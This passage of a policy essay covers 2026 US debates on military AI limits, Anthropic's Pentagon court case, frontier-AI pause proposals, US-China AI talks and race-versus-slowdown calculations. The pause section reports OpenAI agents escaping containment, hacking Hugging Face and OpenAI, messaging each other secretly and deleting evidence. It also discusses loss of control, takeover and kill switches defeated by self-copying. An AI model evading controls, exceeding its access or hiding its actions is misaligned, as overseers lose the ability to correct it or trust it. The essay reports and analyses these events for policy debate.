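On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that American firms could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the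 executive.

The Clearinghouse's docket lists more than a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one, from Thayer, supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had warned in 2021 that antitrust bills would endanger national security, also supported Anthropic.

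### What the bills would forbid

Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon should use AI to watch Americans or to kill without a person's approval. That is a question for Congress, whose members are also elected. Slotkin introduced her bill, S. 4113, two weeks after Hegseth signed the label. By then Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was drafting his own limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which he hoped to attach to the annual defence bill.

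Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, followed on 2 June with the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that the Act would also require senior officials to approve high-consequence uses of AI and tell Congress about them. A week later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which has its own section on AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, compares the draft with the senators' separate proposals. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes some of the draft's wording.

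| | People in the United States | Lethal force | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, March | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting "without an individualized, articulable legal basis" | No autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision"; one-year waivers | No AI for "the execution of launching or detonating" them |
| Gillibrand, June | No domestic surveillance of Americans | Most fully autonomous weapons barred; semi-autonomous missile defence and target selection allowed | No AI for launching or targeting them |
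| Senate committee, June | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting, in less specific terms | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with design and testing rules | No AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" |

The surveillance limits in the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), Slotkin's bill, apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", so they cover records that the Pentagon buys and close the gap in Amodei's example. The word "individualized" means that the Pentagon would need a reason for each person it studies. A counter-intelligence office could use AI to study the movements of a foreign agent it has reason to suspect, but it could not run the same search on everyone whose phone appears in a city's location data. The bill settles cases like this, which a comparison with China leaves open.

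The protection has weak points. The bill does not require a warrant, so the Pentagon would judge for itself whether it had a legal basis. Another sentence bans using AI "solely" to monitor activities such as protest, but an official could get around this by naming a second purpose. The ban would apply to the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, but not to the FBI.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would limit autonomous weapons less strictly than her office's description suggests. Her office said the bill would make sure that humans authorize when and how these weapons fire, but the text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, already requires appropriate human judgment, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, as Liang notes. A commander might decide that the appropriate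 level for a ship's missile defences is one decision to switch them on. The limit would therefore hinder the military less than it first appears to, and it would also restrain the use of autonomous weapons less.

The bill preserves the difference between Amodei's two refusals. The defence secretary could waive the weapons limit for up to a year at a time, after certifying that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system goes against a commander's intent no more often than trained human operators do. That turns Amodei's complaint about reliability into a legal test that a reliable enough weapon could pass. The surveillance and nuclear bans have no waiver.

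On nuclear weapons, Slotkin would forbid AI in the "execution" of a launch, while the committee's version would forbid it in the "decision to initiate" one. The committee's wording better addresses the usual fear that a machine will start a war. Both versions leave room for AI that advises. A false warning of incoming missiles from such a system could lead a president to order a launch, even though the AI neither decided on it nor carried it out. Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting goes further, but the committee left it out.

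### The combined argument in the defence bill

Slotkin's bill opens with a non-binding declaration that the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to keep its global military preeminence, and cites Trump's AI action plan in support. In the same sentence, the bill calls for the Pentagon's use of AI to be "secure and reliable". Gillibrand promised that her limits were "not to stifle technological progress", but she did not present them as a way to beat rivals. The committee paired its rules with a call for the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

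This probably made the limits easier for Republicans to accept. A senator could vote for them as part of a build-up, without siding with a company the president had called radical. In early June Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her proposals to go into the committee's base text, the version that members then amend, and that this meant both parties agreed. Republicans did accept AI limits there, but Liang found that the text mostly followed a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced on 8 June.

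Republicans also had reasons for their support other than the rivalry with China. Vice President JD Vance had told Air Force cadets to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision-makers in war. Thom Tillis, the one senator who had voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws, called the administration's treatment of Anthropic "sophomoric", according to Axios.

The limits that survived in committee are an odd set if competition with China was the main concern. The nuclear limit is a flat ban, which makes sense because it takes almost nothing away from the military. The limit on weapons uses the Pentagon's own flexible phrase but adds detailed requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the system must keep records of how it chose its targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts,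 though the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Only the surveillance limit lost detail, although it would weaken the country least against China's armed forces. Liang judged the committee's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. If the committee's text doesn't cover purchased data, the practice in Amodei's example would remain legal. The likelier obstacle to a strict ban is that agencies want the data, and they would want it even without a race with China.

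The House Armed Services Committee asked for less. Its version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive on autonomous weapons and military AI, considering many of the same issues but with more freedom to decide. Trump had ordered a rewrite of that directive on 5 June. Relying on the directive would let the Pentagon set its own limits. Slotkin's bill would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the directive as it stood on 25 January 2023, so a later rewrite could not loosen the limits on those uses.

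By early December 2026 none of these limits had become law. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, but the Senate's had not moved beyond committee. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the final version. On 3 December senators were still deciding which chip measures to add to the bill. The two chambers had yet to choose between the Senate committee's rules for military AI and the House's request that the Pentagon revise its own rules.

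## Proposals to pause or slow frontier AI

The defence bills cover what the Pentagon may do with AI. In September 2026, politicians and AI companies were also arguing about whether to stop or slow the development of more capable systems, whoever uses them. Opponents of a slowdown usually replied that China would carry on developing them.

Members of Congress had discussed this question a year earlier, on 25 June 2025, when the House committee on competition with China held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Much of the discussion was about chips and military power, but some of it was about loss of control. Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, wanted the United States to win the commercial and military race but thought no country could win a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.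 Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of such a system and leave every government to deal with it.

### The calls to slow down

By September 2026 people who worried about this could point to the escape of OpenAI's agents. The company had given them extremely difficult tasks and tried to keep them off the internet. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) writes that more than 1,000 of them got online anyway, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and deleted evidence of what they had done. They hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being evaluated, then hacked OpenAI itself, and none of them told a human. Sanders quotes Ajeya Cotra, an independent investigator, who said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure is an impression, since there is no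 scale for measuring this, but OpenAI itself said its agents could now "work around technical controls" and take dangerous actions that no human had directed.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause would last until new federal safety rules were in place, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sanders also wanted the government to work to prevent anyone in the world from building superintelligence. He wrote that an AI that escaped human control would be "humanity's problem" rather than an American or Chinese one.

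That answers the claim that it matters who builds the system first, at least for systems nobody can control. But it supports a worldwide agreement better than an American pause, and Sanders proposed starting the pause without waiting for an agreement. Giella reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders, in a Senate speech after the midterm elections, conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". People who fear a Chinese victory can use the same maxim, so caution doesn't favour either side if both feared outcomes are irreversible.

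Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, asked for something closer to an agreement. He hoped that people in China building the same technology would reach the same conclusion, and said it should be easy to cooperate on "mutual slowing". When Amodei himself called for a slowdown, Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Altman said the companies would need the government's help with "international coordination", according to *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026).

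David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science, told the companies that they could solve the problem themselves by agreeing not to build superintelligence. He had a point, since the people asking for a slowdown were also setting the pace. But a promise by Anthropic does not bind Google, and a promise by both would not bind a Chinese developer.

According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose alarmed description of the OpenAI incident Sanders had quoted, asked what a pause would be for and argued that one could increase the risk of an AI takeover. If companies stopped training new models for two years but factories kept making chips, the first model after the pause could be a much bigger jump than usual, and researchers would have skipped the intermediate models that might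 have taught them how to control it. Sanders wanted the pause to be used to write rules, but whether rules would be enough depends on whether anyone knows what they should require.

### Trump's reply

On 13 September, reporters asked Trump about Amodei's proposal. He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) adds that he accepted the need for some regulation, without giving specifics, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said that winning would help address the risks. According to Phillips, he worried aloud around the same time that the country would end up in "a very bad position" if it lost.

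Trump gave two separate replies. The first is that the danger is imaginary, which would be reason enough to reject a pause without any comparison with China. The second, the race argument, is that losing to China would be worse than the danger. Ted Cruz made this argument more vividly when he said he would rather have "American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots". That preference is reasonable if the robots obey orders, but the warnings in September were mostly about machines that would not obey them.

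Congress did not settle on a response. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away". He also wanted to keep the American advantage over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted to slow the pace of development. Neither offered concrete steps. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

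Concern about AI crossed party lines. In the same week, Sanders and Stephen Bannon, an ally of Trump, both spoke at a conference that called for a more human approach to AI. Cruz was working on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Phillips found a developing consensus that companies should have a "kill switch" to turn off all their products. This is the safety measure least likely to offend people worried about China, because it would barely slow anyone in the AI race until somebody used it. It would also be least reliable when it was most needed, if the agents had already copied themselves elsewhere or hidden what they were doing.

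### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China were already discussing AI guardrails while Trump was rejecting them in public. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI when Xi Jinping arrived for a state visit on 23 September. At the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

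They agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their published accounts differ over what the dialogue is about. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, calls the talks the AI Dialogue and lists them seventh of the eight. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and such a ban would be hard to write into a treaty if one party used the word for AI in general.

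If an American company's agents escaped and broke into computers in Shanghai, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a phone call through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz noted that the governments had not specified which incidents would qualify or what they would have to tell each other. The channel is also for use after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't slow anyone down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

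When Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contained this agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

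"Human control" has at least two meanings here. In Bessent's version, a person takes part in a military decision. A general who approves a target the software suggested would satisfy that, even with ten seconds to decide and no idea how the software chose it. In the September warnings, human control means that people can correct or stop an AI system, including one in a company's laboratory with no connection to the armed forces. According to China's account of the Shenzhen talks, the countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). That wording is broad enough to cover both meanings, so two governments can endorse it without agreeing to any limit on what their companies build.

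The talks still weaken one part of Trump's case. He gave China's ambition as the reason for refusing to slow down, yet Xi was the one who asked for safeguards at both meetings. That does not prove that Beijing would accept limits. China is behind, so it risks little by asking, because its developers could catch up to any ceiling that applied equally to both countries. Neither government published a limit that it would accept for its own companies. Still, Xi's requests mean that nobody can confidently say China would refuse, since Washington has not proposed a specific limit to Beijing in any public document from the talks.

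### The case against slowing down

The best argument against a pause is that the first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage, meaning that it could defeat any rival, perhaps by finding the rival's missile submarines or building a defence that made the rival's nuclear weapons useless. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers, who are seven or eight months behind, would continue and get there first. If they failed to control the system, Americans would suffer as much as from an American failure. If they succeeded, the Chinese Communist Party would have power over every other country that no later election or uprising could take away.

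So a pause by one country might not reduce the danger from uncontrolled AI at all, and it would add the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. The country that pauses also loses its influence over how carefully AI is developed. If the leading country keeps developing AI, it might at least use some of its lead to work on safety.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose racing, give a numerical example of this. They imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares above all about its own survival considers those outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead because the risk is lower, even though this means risking human extinction.

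That conclusion is sensitive to two factors the example omits: how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with extinction, and what victory would do to the United States. If Chinese dominance were 40 percent as bad as extinction, and China also had a 10 percent chance of losing control, the expected harm from holding back would be 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 0.09, slightly less than the 0.10 from going ahead. Even if foreign domination were as bad as extinction, a one-in-nine chance that an American victory led to equally bad rule at home would make the two choices equally bad.

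### Why the winner could still lose

The title of Katzke and Futerman's paper refers to a 2024 recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Their main argument starts from the race argument's own assumptions. They argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race itself risks war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home.

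A race for a decisive military advantage makes loss of control both more harmful and more likely. Few systems would be more dangerous to lose control of than one that can defeat the world's armed forces. Such a system would also be harder to control, because an advantage can be decisive only if AI improves too fast for other countries to respond. Techniques that worked on one generation of models might fail on the next, which could be vastly more capable, and researchers would have little time to develop new methods. The race also adds pressure to move staff and computing power from control to capability.

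Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They count being overtaken as one of the risks of racing, because only one side can win and the side that starts the race may lose. They think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, as the China specialists also told Transformer, and that an American sprint could provoke China into a race.

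A defender of the race can correctly answer that the danger of losing control exists in any country that builds the system, so it gives no reason to prefer a Chinese winner. But this does not show that winning is safe, because a race can raise the danger for both countries at once. The relevant comparison is between a future in which developers on both sides hurry and one in which at least one side takes more time.

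The second danger is war. If a government believed a rival's AI system would make its nuclear weapons useless within months, it might attack the rival's data centres before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely because its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal it. Or China might prefer to compete because it thought it had a good chance of winning.

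The third way undermines the plan to use a lead for safety. If China stays calm only while the race is close, an American lead long enough to leave months for testing would also tempt Beijing to attack. Spying reduces this problem, because a rival that can steal the model has less need to attack, but it also makes the lead less useful.

This is the most speculative of the three dangers. A Chinese attack on American data centres would risk nuclear war, so Chinese leaders would have to be very sure of what the Americans were about to build. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might misjudge who was ahead. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and acknowledge that advanced AI might reduce miscalculation or help monitor arms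 control agreements. If Fearon is right, superintelligence would give less of a military advantage, which weakens both a rival's reason to strike first and the original reason to race.

These arguments apply mainly to people who believe superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Most American politicians want a general technological lead over China and have not thought much about superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that pursuing such a lead need not involve a race to superintelligence. Someone can want more chips, better military software and faster adoption in factories and still support a ban on superintelligence. Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" does not distinguish between a general lead and superintelligence.

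### Victory and democracy at home

The third danger is power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting control through AI. This danger remains even if engineers control the system perfectly. A system that gives one country a decisive advantage over all others gives its operator, which might be a company, a project director or a few security officials, the same advantage over everyone else in that country. Katzke and Futerman write that this would make a successful coup "far more likely", and that democracy would then depend on the goodwill of the people in charge.

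They add that a project in a race has to move fast and in secret, without public input. Congress would learn about it late, if at all, and the courts would be asked not to interfere with a matter of national survival. The D.C. Circuit already took into account that the country was at war when it declined to suspend the Pentagon's label on Anthropic, and that dispute was over a contract for an existing product. A government that believed it was weeks from superintelligence would have a much stronger claim to secrecy.

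This turns the resemblance argument against the race. The usual reason to want an American victory is that the United States divides power between a president, a legislature and courts, while China does not. If building the winning system means setting aside that division of power, an American victory could remove the reason for wanting one. Kennan's warning about becoming like the adversary concerned officials who might copy Soviet methods on purpose. Here officials could make the United States more like China by winning the race, even if they had no wish to imitate Beijing.

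Katzke and Futerman go too far when they call it unlikely that democracy would survive an American win. They treat the American project as a single organisation, but in 2026 three American companies were competing at the frontier, and none of them could dominate the country while the other two had similar systems. Competition therefore protects against a coup, but it also adds to the danger of losing control of AI, because it pushes each company to skip tests that its rivals might skip. Merging the companies into one national project would remove that pressure and would put everything under one director. Governments cannot easily reduce both dangers by changing the number of companies.

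Safeguards built into the AI itself might help. Katzke and Futerman compare the problem to soldiers, whom most people want to refuse illegal orders, and say that a superintelligence would need constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. In the Anthropic case, however, the D.C. Circuit's majority treated the possibility that a model might refuse what government users asked as a security problem. An AI that can refuse an officer's orders looks unreliable to the Pentagon, but for people worried about a coup, it may be the last safeguard against an order to fire on a crowd.

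Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations gave a smaller example of how haste can weaken rules without anyone repealing them, at a discussion that Hendrix (2026) published as *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. She said a data centre in Memphis had harmed people living nearby because officials, in the rush to build, had cut short the permitting process meant to protect them. She thought the United States would lead best by relying on its strengths, including openness, due process and accountability.

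### Whether both countries could stop

If racing is so dangerous for everyone, both governments might prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so agreements collapse.

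They illustrate it with a table of payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their definition requires that the racer get 2 and the other 0. (The printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, if the row player's payoff is listed first as usual.) If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better when p is above one in nine, so a country needs only a little trust in its rival to prefer it.

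The result depends almost entirely on the value of winning the race alone, set here at 2. If it were 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident in its rival. If it were above 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would help. Someone who thinks the winner will probably control its system, avoid a war and remain a democracy should assign winning a high value. Governments would therefore have to agree about the dangers before a treaty appealed to both of them. Trump called the worst fears a "hoax".

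An agreement also requires each side to verify the other's compliance. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which governments have verified agreements before. Events since 2024 make that expectation doubtful. Companies sell their frontier models to the public, train them in the same kind of data centre as everything else and use them to help build their successors. An inspector could find a large data centre from its electricity use and count the processors, but would struggle to tell whether they were running a commercial model or a prohibited one.

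A limit on total computing power would be easier to check than a limit on how capable a model is. But even counting chips is difficult, as the wide range in Feith's figures for smuggled processors shows. China also makes its own chips, and developers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer chips.

Inspections would also reveal secrets, because anyone who looked closely enough at a data centre to rule out a banned project would learn a lot about how the company builds its permitted ones. Washington spent 2026 trying to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, so it would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Beijing also has reasons to refuse American inspectors.

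Analysts who spoke to CBS News named distrust as the obstacle, according to *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The American rule against Chinese use of overseas data centres took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so an official in Beijing could reasonably doubt that Washington wanted mutual restraint. Officials in Washington could doubt any promise from a government that no domestic court or newspaper can hold to its word. The incident channel is a modest way to begin, since each side will sometimes learn of the other's accidents independently and can then see whether the other reports them.

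### An example with invented numbers

The disagreement becomes clearer in a simple calculation. All the numbers in it are invented, and their only purpose is to show which ones matter. Let q be the chance that the rival wins. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if our own country wins, b the chance of catastrophe if the rival wins, and d the chance that our own victory, without a catastrophe, ends in authoritarian rule at home. A catastrophe costs 1, and authoritarian rule costs V, a number between 0 and 1. Authoritarian rule follows if the rival wins and avoids catastrophe. The expected loss is then:

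(1 − q)(a + (1 − a)dV) + q(b + (1 − b)V)

The first part covers futures in which our country wins, and the second covers futures in which the rival wins. With q = 0.1, a = 0.1, b = 0.1 and d = 0.2, racing gives 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.18V) + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9V), or 0.10 + 0.252V. The table compares this with two possible outcomes of slowing down.

| Policy | q | a | b | d | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
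| Race | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 + 0.252V |
| Slow down with safeguards, rival gains a little | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 + 0.256V |
| Slow down with safeguards, rival gains a lot | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 + 0.417V |

In the second row, slowing down halves the risks of catastrophe and authoritarian rule at home but doubles the rival's chance of winning. Slowing down has a lower expected loss than racing for every V up to 1, so even someone who thinks authoritarian rule is as bad as extinction should slow down. This is surprising, since that person has the most to fear from a Chinese victory.

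Authoritarian rule can come from losing to the rival or from losing democracy at home. If catastrophes are left out, a racing country has a 10 percent chance of losing to the rival and, in the remaining 90 percent of cases, a 20 percent chance of losing its own democracy, for a total of 28 percent. A country that slows down has a 20 percent chance of losing to the rival and, in the remaining 80 percent of cases, a 10 percent chance of losing its own democracy, which is also 28 percent in total. The two policies are almost equally likely to end in authoritarian rule, but slowing down is less likely to end in catastrophe.

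If slowing down instead raises the rival's chance to 40 percent, as in the third row, slowing down is better only when V is below about 0.18. That means considering authoritarian rule less than a fifth as bad as catastrophe, which many people who make the race argument would not. The safeguards are the same in both rows, and only the amount of ground the rival gains differs.

The result is nearly as sensitive to d. Suppose the rival's chance rises only to 20 percent, but the safeguards deal with technical accidents and do nothing to protect democracy, so d stays at 0.2. The expected loss becomes 0.06 + 0.332V, and slowing down is better only when V is below 0.5. Two people can therefore agree about the chance of catastrophe and about how terrible Chinese dominance would be, and still disagree about a pause because one expects a three-week setback and the other expects the rival to win the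 race.

Under an agreement with China, the rival no longer gains from our delay. If both countries slowed down, q might stay at 0.1 while a and b both fell to 0.05 and d to 0.1, giving 0.05 + 0.181V, less than any row in the table. If China cheats, our country ends up in the third row. An agreement is better than racing if the chance that China complies is above about 38 percent at V = 0.5, or about 53 percent at V = 1, so people who are more afraid of authoritarian rule need better inspections to prefer an agreement.

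The model leaves out war, and it treats foreign and home-grown authoritarian rule as equally bad, though some people would find one much easier to escape than the other. It also treats slowing down and protecting democracy as a single choice, but a country can do one without the other. It could keep racing and still require its agencies to state a reason for monitoring each person, as Slotkin's bill does, or make the companies that build the most powerful systems answer to more than one branch of government. If such rules halved d without causing any delay, the expected loss of racing would fall from 0.10 + 0.252V to 0.10 + 0.171V.

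## China's own AI rules and the cost of safety rules

In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an order inviting AI companies to let the government test their most powerful new models 90 days before release. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, telling reporters "We're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Two weeks later he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days and kept the testing voluntary (Sheehan 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*).

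Trump's reason makes sense only if testing slows American developers while Chinese developers face no similar requirements. Sheehan, the Carnegie Endowment specialist, says Chinese companies have worked under the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years.

### China's binding rules

Opponents of American AI rules often say that China has none. In a January 2025 post, the investor David Sacks wrote that President Biden's AI order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that it obviously would not. Abiri (2025) quotes the post in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and calls the idea that Chinese AI is unregulated largely a myth.

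By then Beijing had regulated recommendation algorithms for almost three years and had restricted deepfakes. Its most important rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI, took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first register and test it. The model must correctly answer at least 90 percent of thousands of test questions on subjects that include "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination. The company must also screen its training data. Since then the government has required labels on AI-generated content and has begun to address psychological harm and job losses.

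The tests caused delays. Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, waited about six months for its security assessment, according to Abiri. Other companies waited several months, and some gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Approvals came faster once regulators standardised the paperwork, and companies had registered 346 services by March 2025.

China still has no general AI law. Its officials issued narrow rules quickly and revised them often, which Sheehan thinks helped companies keep innovating. On 3 November 2026 an official of the state planning agency said the government would speed up comprehensive AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The official also promised laws to secure the supply of data, computing power and algorithms, so the plan is partly industrial policy. The national legislature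 put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

### Protecting users and censoring them

A European privacy regulator would support parts of the Chinese rules. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures banned companies from profiling users by their activity and let people complain when a chatbot's output infringed on their likeness or privacy. The same draft required output to "reflect the Socialist Core Values". O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values*, points out that the draft limited companies but not the government's own use of AI.

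The first article of the final measures still lists both national security and the lawful rights of citizens as purposes, according to the English version of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on Digital Policy Alert.

Chinese citizens have little say over how officials balance the two. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, describes how Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised face recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. When she later warned that a national internet ID would greatly expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. In 2023 police in Shanghai questioned a man who had gone to a Halloween parade dressed as a surveillance camera.

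Complaints about companies get further than complaints about the government. A Chinese court recently ruled that an employer could not dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken his job, and the case was widely discussed. But the government has imprisoned human rights lawyers and crushed independent organisations, and China has no counterpart to the parents, privacy groups and state officials who defeated the American moratorium.

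Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, two academics at British universities, argue that companies and social actors, as well as the state, shape China's AI safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*. That fits Sheehan's account, in which companies and researchers help write the technical standards. Chen and Xu's argument is less convincing about state surveillance, the subject over which Lao lost her account and the one that matters most to the resemblance argument.

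China's regulation of AI is therefore a good answer to the claim that rules would burden only American companies. It is not evidence that China respects rights, and it is a poor guide to what Chinese officials mean by safety. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. His ministry runs China's civilian intelligence service, and Wang argues that Beijing counts ideological control and regime security as core parts of "AI safety".

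### What China is racing for

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has made the best-known case that the AI race is largely a Western invention. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world, and concludes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). His claim is about what Beijing is doing now, and he thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let whoever is ahead keep that advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

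Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that a government bent on racing would hardly keep loosening its own chip controls, as Washington has. The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that there is some kind of race, but describes China's strategy as "fast follow" in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025). China would tolerate models one or two years behind for about a decade while it built up chip production, and would try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. Leaders who expected superintelligence soon would worry more about the delay.

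Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the high ground in core AI technologies. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, in 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. In July 2026 a spokesman for China's planning agency listed trillion-parameter models from DeepSeek and Moonshot among the country's advances of the past half-year, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). These statements support the view that China wants to lead in AI, but they do not reveal a state project to reach superintelligence first.

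The gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence of China's motives, but it does show what China could do if its aims changed. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a public ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. He takes this as proof that leads don't last. The 2026 figures put the lead at around 3 percent, so if the numbers are comparable, China stopped closing the gap in early 2025. Sheehan also judged in June 2026 that American companies had regained some of their advantage, because they have far more capital and computing power.

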